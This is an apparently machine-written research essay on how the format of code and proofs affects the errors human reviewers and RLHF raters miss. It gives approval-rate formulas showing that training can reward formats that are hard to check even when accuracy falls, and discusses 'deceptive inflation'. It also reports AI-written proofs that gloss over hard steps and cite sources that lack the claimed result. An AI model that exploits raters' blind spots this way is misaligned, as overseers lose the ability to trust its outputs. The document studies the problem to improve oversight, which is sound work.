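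Davies tested how such expectations develop by giving 45 programmers Pascal programs with a gap and three fragments that could fill it. One fragment followed convention, and the others broke it, in some cases introducing an error. In a program that printed square roots, for instance, one fragment turned positive numbers negative. Experts and intermediate programmers mostly chose the conventional fragment, while novices chose all three about equally often. In a second set of programs, which tested stylistic rules such as the one about names, only the experts strongly preferred the conventional fragment. The study measured preference more than bug detection, but it shows that experts' habits help them choose good code quickly when it looks conventional, an advantage they could lose when it doesn't.

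Experts sometimes notice a broken convention, and then it may slow them down instead of making them less accurate. *Tacit Programming Knowledge* by Soloway and Ehrlich describes an earlier experiment in which a program needlessly set a variable to zero before a loop. Advanced programmers still mostly filled the gap in the program with the right kind of instruction, but they took significantly longer than novices to respond. Without the stray line, they were faster than novices. Their answers alone would have shown little effect.

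Under a time limit, that delay could lead to an error. And if experts do no better than novices on unconventional code, hiring more experienced raters may help less than developers expect. This matters for RLHF because training can change how a model writes code. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, programs became less readable.

### Names and spacing

Smaller changes matter too. Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, asked 162 people to predict the exact output of ten short programs in the language Python. Participants had two years of Python experience on average. Each saw one of two or three versions of every program, and most saw the code as an image so that they couldn't easily run it. One of the programs was in essence this:

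```
for i in [1, 2, 3, 4]:
    print("The count is", i)

    print("Done counting")
```

The last line has the same indentation as the first print instruction, so it belongs to the loop and runs four times. Python ignores the two blank lines, but 59% of responses treated "Done counting" as coming after the loop when the blank lines were present, compared with 15% when they were absent. The researchers found no sign that more experienced people made this mistake less often.

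Hansen and colleagues cite earlier work that associates blank lines with more readable code. Their own results are compatible with that work, because blank lines help when they separate parts of a program that really are separate, and here they suggested a boundary that didn't exist. A general rule such as "use more blank lines" could therefore help with one program and hurt with another.

Another program did three lines of arithmetic, written either with ordinary single spaces or with extra spaces that lined up the operators in columns. Most people in a pilot test said the columns were easier to read. In the experiment, people were no faster with this less usual layout, but they were less likely to do the operations in the wrong order. Measuring only speed would not have shown this advantage.

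Names can mislead in the same way. One program passed a variable with the value 4 through functions called "add_1" and "twice", two times each. The functions changed only their own copy of the number and returned nothing, so the variable was still 4 at the end. About half of the participants gave a wrong answer, typically 22, the result the names imply. More experienced Python programmers made this mistake less often. In ordinary software, a function called "twice" that doubles nothing would be a bug, and these readers would have missed it. But both versions of the program used these function names, so the experiment can't show how many people would have noticed the problem with neutral names.

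People with more Python experience made one mistake more often. The longest program filtered two lists, printed the results, and then printed the numbers that the original lists had in common. In 22% of responses, the last line instead gave the numbers that the filtered lists had in common. One participant explained afterwards that this had seemed like the next logical step. Experience presumably made the mistake more likely because in most programs a later step does use the results of an earlier one.

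Other changes affected only speed. Three versions of a program calculated the areas of two rectangles, and almost everyone got the answer right in all of them. But when the code stored corners as pairs of coordinates instead of separate numbers, beginners in Python took an estimated one minute longer, a delay that shrank quickly with experience. Putting functions in an unexpected order slowed beginners by about 21 seconds. Participants had time for these delays because the whole session lasted 45 minutes, but a rater on a strict time limit may not.

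Automatic formatters can standardise spacing before anyone reads the code, but they don't fix misleading names or replace an odd way of calculating an average with a common one.

### The same bug in two layouts

In all of these experiments, people predicted outputs or filled gaps. An experiment with intermediate computing students came closer to measuring bug detection. The faulty code made the common mistake of reading a position in a list before checking that the position existed. A program with this mistake fails if, for example, it tries to read the sixth item in a five-item list.

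The students were more likely to notice the same mistake when the code spread it over separate steps. When each check had its own "if" statement, 54% recognised that the code would lead to an error, compared with 35% when both checks were joined by "and" in a single expression.

Unlike with the hard-to-read fonts, suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the higher detection rate here, because the students were more accurate with separate statements in general, and the advantage was largest where the order of the checks caused an error. But neither layout is unusual, and even with the better one, nearly half of the students missed the bug.

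### Code that reviewers believe an AI wrote

Raters in RLHF usually know that a model wrote what they are judging, which may change how they read it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file, while a device tracked their eye movements. In two of the files, a label marked certain passages as AI-generated and gave the prompt behind them. Human developers had actually written all of the code, which the researchers took from pre-October 2021 versions of projects. The same passages were labelled for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

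People spent more time looking at passages with the label. They spent about five seconds longer on a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds without the label, and about 15 seconds longer on a 25-line passage, an increase of 60%. There was hardly any difference for very short passages.

The label did not change how far reviewers' eyes jumped. People usually make short jumps when they read closely and long ones when they skim. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the code they took for AI output but were no more thorough, although many said they had been. But jump length is an indirect measure of thoroughness, since someone who looks at a line for longer may be thinking harder about it without making shorter jumps.

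The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't measure who found them, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra time helped. The earlier eye-tracking studies they cite don't settle this. In a study by Chandrika and colleagues, people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs, but they may have kept looking at a bug because they had found it. Park and colleagues found that logical errors in the code made no difference to total review time, whereas simpler nesting reduced the time people spent looking at the code. The time a reviewer spends may therefore depend more on the form of the code than on whether it is correct.

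Reviewers' expectations of AI also affected what they looked for. Twenty of the 32 said they used the same criteria for all of the code, while the other 12 adjusted theirs. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. If a model writes tidy code with a subtle logical error, the reviewers who trust it most may be checking the style rather than the logic.

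Fourteen participants used the prompt in the label. Some read it as a description of the code's purpose, and others checked the code against it as a requirement. The second group looked back and forth between the prompt and the code. This can reveal that a program does the wrong job, which a reviewer who reads only the code may miss.

The label could also change how readers interpreted unusual code. One game developer said that if a person had written strangely complex code, there was probably a reason for it, but that the same complexity in an AI-written function would immediately look strange. Several others said their first thought on seeing complex AI code was that it was unnecessarily complex. Raters who think this way may be suspicious of an odd program from a model instead of taking it for expert work, but they would still need time to trace it to find out whether it is wrong.

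## How the form of a proof affects the errors checkers find

Checkers have to rely on reading a proof written in ordinary words and symbols, because they can't run it on a few inputs as they can a program. They could therefore miss more errors when the proof's form is hard to read.

### How mathematicians check a proof

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while they judged short arguments in number theory, a field none of them specialised in. Weber presented four of the arguments as students' work and the others as submissions to a journal.

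Seven of the eight checkers started with the structure, looking at whether the argument's assumptions suited the kind of proof it was meant to be. All eight rejected an argument that was meant to show that n is a multiple of 3 whenever n² is, but assumed in its second line that n is a multiple of 3.

They then went line by line. Weber counted 225 times when a mathematician had to judge a claim. They accepted 122 of these claims at once, without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide on six. They doubted the other 77 at first and then accepted them. They worked out a proper proof of the step in only 15 of those cases, gave an informal reason in 33 and relied on examples alone in 19. One mathematician tried only a = 2 before accepting that 3^a + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 8 for every even a, which is true but can't be established by a single example.

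Trust in the author also played a part. Six of the eight said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's, and four said they would be quicker to assume a dubious line was wrong if a student had written it. In *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) found that students and researchers sometimes rate an argument as more persuasive when it carries an expert's name. In their model, the name matters only when the reader is already uncertain. A format the reader can't follow would create such uncertainty, so it might give the author's reputation more weight.

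Unfamiliar material can lead even experts to check either more or less. One of Weber's mathematicians said that outside their own field they don't trust their intuition and have to check every step. Another said they would probably just believe a proof from a field they didn't know, at least if it was in print.

The shortcuts did no visible harm here, since all eight mathematicians rejected all three clearly wrong arguments. But the arguments were short, and a long proof gives a checker more chances to trust a wrong step. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) recounts how the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found, years after publication, that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong. The error survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

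### Where readers look

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they read six arguments, five of them from Weber's set, with no time limit. Three of the arguments contained clear mistakes, and the validity of the other three was debatable.

| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
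|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 3, first version (clear mistake) | 0 | 9 |
| Multiples of 3, fourth version (clear mistake) | 0 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 (clear mistake) | 0 | 8 |
| Multiples of 3, second version (debatable) | 7 | 11 |
| Multiples of 3, third version (debatable) | 5 | 4 |
| Integral of 1/x (debatable) | 6 | 11 |

The students accepted the three clearly wrong arguments as valid in 28 of 54 judgements (52%), and the mathematicians never did. Reading time doesn't explain this, because it did not differ significantly between the two groups.

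Students spent 55% of their time looking at formulas, and mathematicians spent 45%. Both groups looked at the formulas for about six minutes, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which carry most of the logic. The mathematicians' eyes also moved between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock take this as a sign that they were looking for the unstated reason why one line follows from another.

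The mistake in the argument about primes is the statement, written in plain words, that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. Nine is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3. A reader who tried only 5, 13 and 17 would find nothing wrong.

Mathematicians' accounts of how they read may be unreliable. Several told Weber that they first glance through a proof to get the big picture, but those in the eye-movement study typically didn't reach the last line until half their reading time had passed. A later study, *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, found no sign of skimming with research papers either.

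Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked experts and novices to understand one proof and assess the validity of another, and found negligible differences between how they read for the two tasks. If raters are like these participants, telling them to look for mistakes may not change how they read.

### The missing experiment on notation

No published experiment seems to have compared how many checkers catch the error in the same flawed proof when it is presented in different notations or layouts. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of how unfamiliar formats affect the errors checkers miss.

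The two studies above accidentally come close to testing the effect of form. Weber's version of the flawed argument about primes used the notation "congruent to 1 (mod 4)" and a product symbol, while Inglis and Alcock's version spoke of remainders and wrote the product out. Every mathematician rejected the argument in both forms. This suggests that a modest change of notation doesn't hide a clear error from people who know both notations well. It isn't evidence about people who don't, because Weber tested no students.

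Other studies varied form without counting missed errors, or compared different arguments:

- Martin and Harel (1989), as Weber reports, found that trainee primary school teachers would accept flawed arguments in the traditional two-column layout but find valid proofs in paragraphs unacceptable. Here the familiar layout was the one that let errors through.
- Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, found that mathematicians and successful students were more persuaded by a picture when a passage of text described it. They measured persuasion, which can rise for good and bad arguments alike.
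- Healy and Hoyles (2000), whom Inglis and Alcock cite, found that school students expected algebraic arguments to get the best marks even when the algebra was nonsense. This resembles Eriksson's result with the meaningless equation.

Inglis and Alcock suggest two changes that might help students check proofs. One is to use fewer symbols, for instance writing "3 is a divisor of n²" instead of "3 | n²". The other is to state the reason for each step, so that readers can judge the reason without having to work it out first. They didn't test either idea, and they warn that detail which helps a beginner may distract a more skilled reader.

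### When experts disagree about what counts as an error

The arguments described as wrong so far were clearly wrong. On the three debatable arguments, the mathematicians in the eye-movement study split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6. Some of their objections were about form. One mathematician rejected the second argument about multiples of 3 because its parts were in the wrong order and poorly explained. A mathematician in Weber's earlier study had rejected the same argument because its first three lines were awkward. The researchers who first used the argument considered it a valid proof, so by their standard both mathematicians rejected a valid proof because of its presentation.

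In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether one short calculus argument was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually kept their view after seeing a reason that others had given for rejecting it. If they had only overlooked a gap, many should have changed their minds, so they seem to have had a different standard for how much a proof may leave out.

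Experts also disagree about proofs in unusual forms. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to a summary by Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a purely visual one, while agreement on the other three arguments was over 98%. The participants knew that many colleagues might not share their view of the two unusual proofs. The five arguments also differed in content, so the split can't be attributed to format alone.

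So in RLHF, a false positive rate depends on a standard that someone has to set. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes two standards for grading proofs. Under the stricter one, suited to a mathematics olympiad, omitting a necessary, nontrivial step is a substantial flaw. Under the other, the same omission is minor if the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason the route fails. A rater who notices the gap could therefore give opposite verdicts under the two standards.

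### Grading proofs that models wrote

This kind of gap is common in proofs by AI models. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 solutions, with two or three assigned to each. The referees repeatedly noted that the solutions treated routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" without giving any, or cited papers that didn't contain the result.

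When a proof gives most of its detail to the easy parts, a referee who checks a sample of lines will mostly see sound ones. The detail may also make the whole proof look careful.

The organisers tried to keep presentation from affecting the verdict. They told referees not to place a comprehensible, correct solution below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition. If a solution had a real gap, the verdict depended on whether the referee would trust another mathematician to fix it without checking the repair. Some answers were still so borderline that Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI solutions "a painful, thankless task".

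The scoring in the next round, in October 2026, took the referees' trouble into account. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank or an admittedly partial one scored zero for correctness. One system declined to submit solutions to five of the ten problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

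The number of gaps expert graders miss is hard to measure because their verdict is usually the only standard available. If two graders overlook the same gap, the solution counts as correct. More effort reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well AI models grade university-level proofs, used 48 graders, who spent over 1,000 hours in total. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

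*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) compares human reviewers with AI graders on submissions that combine a written proof with computer code. Depending on the comparison, the human reviewers were stricter on 19% to 20% of the written proofs and 26% to 38% of the code, while the AI graders were stricter on 14% to 18% of the proofs and 8% to 11% of the code. Written proofs and code differ in content and had partly different reviewers, so these results don't isolate the effect of format. They do suggest that an AI grader's approval is less reliable for code than for written proofs.

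A grader can also misjudge a proof because it differs from the one the grader expected. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared a model's proofs with a longer human proof and marked them as missing a case. Two experts found that the statement being proved didn't require that case and that the proofs were correct.

Journals have a further safeguard that raters lack. Greiffenhagen notes in a study of mathematical peer review that publication is often only the first step in accepting a result, which must also hold up over time and prove useful to other mathematicians. But a rater's approval can be used in training before anyone else has used the answer.

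### What the computer checks in Lean

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean, a programming language for mathematics, in 2013. Few mathematicians read it fluently, but proofs written in Lean don't depend on a human reader to catch faulty steps, because a small program called the kernel can check every step.

*Lean*, an introduction by de Moura, uses the claim that 3 is odd to show how the kernel checks a proof. A number n is odd if there is a natural number k with n = 2k + 1, so a proof has to supply such a k. The kernel accepts k = 1, because 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, and rejects k = 2, which gives 5. It checks longer proofs just as strictly, whether the code is elegant or unreadable.

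The kernel can't check whether the definition matches what people mean by "odd". If someone had mistakenly typed n = 2k, the kernel would accept a proof that 4 is odd.

Rewriting a proof in Lean can also expose errors that its ordinary form concealed. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written sixty pages on a famous open problem about magic squares. A journal's reviewer thought the manuscript very likely contained a mistake, but declined to search for it and suggested using Lean. Fukui did so with the help of AI coding agents and could not formalize one step. The manuscript had shown that a certain kind of polynomial was not the square of another polynomial, but the proof required that the polynomial's values never be square numbers. The first claim does not imply the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square.

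Fukui saw that the manuscript had no proof of the missing claim only after Lean required him to write it down as a separate assumption. Lean didn't point to the faulty passage itself. The work took months, so the extra attention may have helped as much as the new format.

### Familiar formulas with unfamiliar meanings

Once the kernel has ruled out errors of inference, people still have to check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. This can be harder than it looks. In Lean, for example, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, which can't be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0.

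Suppose a shop wants a guarantee that it never sells more items than it has, and a model offers this theorem with a proof:

```
theorem never_oversold (stock sold : ℕ) : stock - sold ≥ 0
```

The theorem is true of any two natural numbers, so it guarantees nothing about the shop, even though it appears to state that stock minus sales is never negative. The kernel will accept a proof because subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0. With 3 items in stock and 5 sold, stock minus sales comes out as 0, and 0 ≥ 0 holds.

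In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The statement 3 − 5 = 0 is therefore true for the natural numbers (ℕ) but false for the integers (ℤ), where 3 − 5 is −2. A reader new to Lean could know what ℕ means and still miss this, because the minus sign looks like the ordinary one. The same convention means that a − b + b is not always a, even though it looks as if it should be. For example, 3 − 5 + 5 is 5.

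Experts nearly made this kind of mistake when stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. The hypothesis says that every input at which the zeta function equals zero has a real part of ½, apart from a known set of "trivial" zeros. The function has no value at the input 1, but Lean's functions need a value for every input, so its library assigns it a value there. Fukui recounts that Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early Lean version of the hypothesis depended on this value, which nobody had deliberately chosen. If it had been zero, the input 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, making the formal hypothesis trivially false. Two other mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, so the formal hypothesis did not have this flaw. The current version explicitly excludes the input 1.

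### Who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

That version became important on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis. He had produced the proof with the AI model Claude. It was more than 17 million lines of Lean, accompanied by a four-page note that didn't contain the argument. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. Within a day, two organisations that support Lean and its library had certified the statement and the proof.

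The machine checked every inference, and several independently written checkers also accepted the proof, which guards against a fault in any one of them. People had written the formal statement years earlier and examined it in public. For this proof, they rebuilt the files on their own computers, listed the axioms it relied on, and used two tools to confirm that the theorem matched the library's statement exactly. One mathematician, Andrew Sutherland, also linked the result to inequalities in ordinary arithmetic that don't mention zeros of the zeta function. This gave readers a second, more familiar form in which to judge what the proof had established.

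Nobody had to follow 17 million lines in an unfamiliar format. For comparison, the original human proof classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, spans hundreds of articles. According to Fukui, no referee read all of it.

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case because its formal statement existed before the proof. Fukui argues that a proof deserves more scrutiny if its author also chose the statement. A model that answers a rater's question in Lean will often write both the statement and the proof. The kernel can then check the proof, but the rater still has to read the theorem and every definition it uses, because writing ℕ in place of ℤ can make a guarantee empty.

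## When training would reward a format that is hard to check

A rater who can't read a Lean definition still has to approve or reject the answer that contains it. Training makes a notation more common only if raters approve answers in that notation more often than the same answers in a plain form.

### The approval rate

Suppose that a share c of a model's answers is correct. Raters reject a share m of the correct answers (the false rejection rate) and approve a share f of the wrong ones (the false positive rate). The share of all answers that they approve is then

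A = c(1 − m) + (1 − c)f

The term c(1 − m) is the share of answers that are correct and approved, and (1 − c)f is the share that are wrong and approved. The table uses invented rates for a model that gets 60% of its answers right in any format.

| Format | m | f | A | Rater mistakes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5% | 30% | 69% | 15 |
| Unfamiliar, and unsure raters approve | 10% | 55% | 76% | 28 |
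| Unfamiliar, and unsure raters reject | 35% | 20% | 47% | 29 |

With the familiar format, raters approve 57 of the 60 correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 69 approvals. The unfamiliar format nearly doubles their mistakes, whether they tend to approve or reject answers they are unsure about. But training would push the model towards the unfamiliar format if they tend to approve those answers, and away from it if they tend to reject them.

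If accuracy is the same in both formats, the unfamiliar one gets more approval when

(1 − c) × (increase in f) > c × (increase in m)

With raters who approve when unsure, the left side is 0.4 × 25 = 10 percentage points and the right side is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so approval rises by 7 points. At these error rates, the unfamiliar format raises approval only if the model gets less than about 83% of its answers right. Above that, wrong answers are so rare that the extra false rejections outnumber the extra false positives. The incentive to use hard-to-check formats should therefore be strongest on difficult questions, where raters probably also need the most help.

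The model could become less accurate without losing approval. If these raters saw only answers in the unfamiliar format, they would approve more than 69% of them as long as the model got more than 40% right. So a model's accuracy could drop from 60% to 45% when it switched formats, and training would still reward the switch.

Even if the model never changes format, training favors correct answers over wrong ones less strongly when the format is hard to check. In the familiar format, correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval from 30% to 95%. In the unfamiliar format with approving raters, the same correction raises it only from 55% to 90%.

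### Formats the model rarely uses

Raters often compare two answers rather than approving each one separately. Suppose a rater judges each answer on its own, picks the one that passes, and chooses at random if both pass or both fail. If the approval rates are 76% for the unfamiliar format and 69% for the familiar one, the unfamiliar format wins 53.5% of comparisons. A reward model that fits these choices scores it about 0.14 points higher.

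How much this small lead matters depends on what the model wrote before. Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model itself produces, so a format that never turns up can't earn a reward. Developers also usually penalise the model for drifting away from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that best balances reward against this penalty:

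new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score/β)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. If every answer in a format gets the same score, a 0.14-point lead multiplies the odds of the unfamiliar format by e^(0.14/β):

| Share of answers in the format before training | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
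| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 4% | 92% |
| 30% | 63% | over 99% |

A strong penalty holds back a rare format, but a weak one may do little. Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02 in their experiment, but real reward models use different scales, so the same β can be a strong penalty in one project and a weak one in another. The formula also describes training that runs until nothing more can be gained, whereas in practice a format that appears once in a million answers may never come up during training.

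### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues analyze the same problem for raters who see only part of what an AI system did. In their theory, a rater considers what the system might have done to produce the part they saw, and judges it by the average value of those possibilities. Suppose raters see only an agent's final report, and 80% of such reports follow successful work. A rater who knows this will value each report at 0.8, where 1 is success and 0 is failure. That overestimates failed work by 0.8 and underestimates successful work by 0.2. Even though the rater reasons correctly, training can still make the system look better by making failed work produce the same kind of report.

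For answers that are simply right or wrong, the approval formula contains the same two errors. Rearranging it gives

A − c = (1 − c)f − cm

The left side is the gap between what training rewards and what developers want. On the right, (1 − c)f is the overestimation and cm is the underestimation. In the familiar format, the gap is 12 − 3 = 9 points. In the unfamiliar format, it is 22 − 6 = 16 points if unsure raters approve and 8 − 21 = −13 points if they reject. Training can increase the gap by raising f, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, or by lowering m.

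Lang and colleagues say "deceptive inflation" occurs when a system looks better because raters overestimate it more, and "overjustification" occurs when raters underestimate it less but its work gets worse. An example of overjustification is a child who vacuums only the rooms their parents are in. The child will get credit for all of the cleaning, but may clean less.

Developers could in principle correct for partial observation if they knew exactly what raters infer from what they see. In the approval formula, this amounts to solving for accuracy:

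c = (A − f) / (1 − m − f)

With approving raters, (0.76 − 0.55) / 0.35 recovers the true 60%. But developers would need to know m and f for each format. The correction also fails if raters approve right and wrong answers equally often, because the denominator is then zero and approval contains no information about accuracy. Lang and colleagues similarly conclude that even perfect knowledge of what raters believe usually leaves some uncertainty about the true value of the system's behaviour.

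### What people vote for

Studies of human preferences deal mostly with lists, bold text and length, and rarely with unfamiliar notation. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the others, and more often contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4, which many developers used as a judge, favoured these features more strongly than people did, and also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

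The preference for longer answers varies between datasets. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the largest recent analysis. It covers 137,113 votes on 116 models from a French government website that works like Chatbot Arena, and it controls for differences in model quality. Bold text had a stronger link with winning than other kinds of formatting did. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. After controlling for length and language as well, the increase was 11%, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%.

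Their measures of language are more relevant to hard-to-read answers. Neither of two standard readability scores was significantly linked to votes, and answers with more long sentences did only slightly worse. Answers with a more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds of winning a vote. These voters didn't clearly penalize difficult prose, so training could drift towards it. But readability scores rely on features like word and sentence length, and people may react differently to a line of algebra or an oddly ordered argument.

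Weak evidence also suggests that people dislike formats that seem out of place. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of a response being preferred when the user had asked for code, but 6% lower odds in writing tasks. However, Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks with an untested keyword method, and code blocks also did well in translation, where they have no obvious purpose.

Bold text may win votes because it helps readers find the main point, or just because it looks appealing. *What Wins a Vote?* can't separate these explanations because it compared existing answers without adding or removing formatting.

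*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a small study, looked more closely at how evaluators treat errors. Three academic researchers judged answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote each one, and two analysts then reviewed the judgements. The three rounds had ten, seven and six prompts. In the last round, the prompts contained traps, such as a question about a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist, and the evaluators had to report errors.

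The evaluators tended to treat long answers and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were poor. One complained that an answer was "too brief" to justify its data, although the analysts considered it clear and complete. In the trap about the charter, the chatbot Gemini correctly said the charter didn't exist but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported this. The study shows that academics who know they are looking for errors may still miss them. It can't show how much the format contributed, because it had so few evaluators and didn't test the same answer in different formats.

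*Style Over Substance* (2025) also found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. It proposed scoring accuracy separately from other qualities. This made AI judges significantly better, especially on facts. It didn't significantly improve the judgements of crowd workers, and a separate accuracy score won't help a rater who hasn't found the error.

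People's measured preferences mainly push models towards familiar, polished writing. That makes a drift into obscure notation less likely, but polished answers can be hard to check too. When Oliveira and colleagues asked about bus passengers' rights, Gemini produced 1,551 words and the chatbot LeChat 386. A rater with five minutes can check a much larger share of the shorter answer, even though both use ordinary prose.

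### How reward models pick up a format

Zhang and colleagues tested AI judges and reward models more directly than they tested people. For each feature, such as bold text, they made 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had the feature removed. An unbiased judge should choose each version about half the time.

| Share of choices for the version with the feature | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
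|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |

The systems agree on bold text but not on emojis or links, so training with one could encourage a format that training with another would discourage. No people judged these pairs, so the results don't show how strongly raters would react to the same changes.

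Reward models can learn to favour a format from very little data. Zhang and colleagues first trained one on comparisons without any lists, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the version with a list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. If raters miss more errors in one unfamiliar notation, a reward model might learn to favour it even though it is rare. Real raters' choices would be less consistent than these artificial pairs, though, so the signal would be weaker.

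The preference then carries over to the language model. Zhang and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 that already used a lot of bold text and lists, and trained it with several reward models. It used more of both afterwards, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither. Training methods in which the model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score increased this use more than a method that used a single batch of answers. This fits the idea that training amplifies formats the model already uses, but the study involved formats that most raters know well.

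Length is less superficial than it looks. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 answer questions in different ways and then judge the results. Answers pasted three times lost more than half of their comparisons with the originals, as did answers padded with loosely related material. Answers won more often when GPT-4 was asked for more detail. A prompt that called for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

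Hu and colleagues conclude that longer answers do better mainly because they contain more information. Each added piece of information is another claim that could be wrong, so added length could make an answer both more useful and harder to check. The judge was GPT-4, and people may weigh detail differently. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 chose the long answer and people chose the concise one. To keep length from deciding the result, Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

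### Style control in rankings

Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking with the same kind of formula that reward models use, but gives each model one strength score for all of its answers. A model that writes longer answers than its rivals may rank higher for that reason alone. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group behind the site, describes a statistical correction called style control:

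P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + w·d)))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in style between the two answers, and w is how much that difference sways votes. Length, lists, headers and bold text each have their own w and d. For length, d depends on the difference in length divided by the total length, so 20 extra words count for more in a 40-word answer than in a 520-word one. Software finds the strengths and values of w that best fit all the votes. The ranking then uses only the strengths, as if the two answers always had the same style.

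Length had the largest effect, with a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has about a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS left out length, the weight of lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to have more lists. Correcting for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

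In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from the same site, by then called LMArena, added emojis and tone to the analysis. Emojis had almost no effect, but a positive tone went with more votes. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell in the ranking after it was adjusted for style and tone. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Developers can evidently optimize for what voters like, whether or not it makes the answers more accurate.

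Style control can't separate an unfair advantage from real quality. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. If the correction removed only bias, the corrected ranking should agree more closely with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this for 38 models on a broad index of such tests. The uncorrected ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. Correcting for formatting lowered it slightly to 0.70, and correcting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. The full correction also moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, so the choice of correction matters a good deal, though nobody can show that it makes the ranking more accurate.

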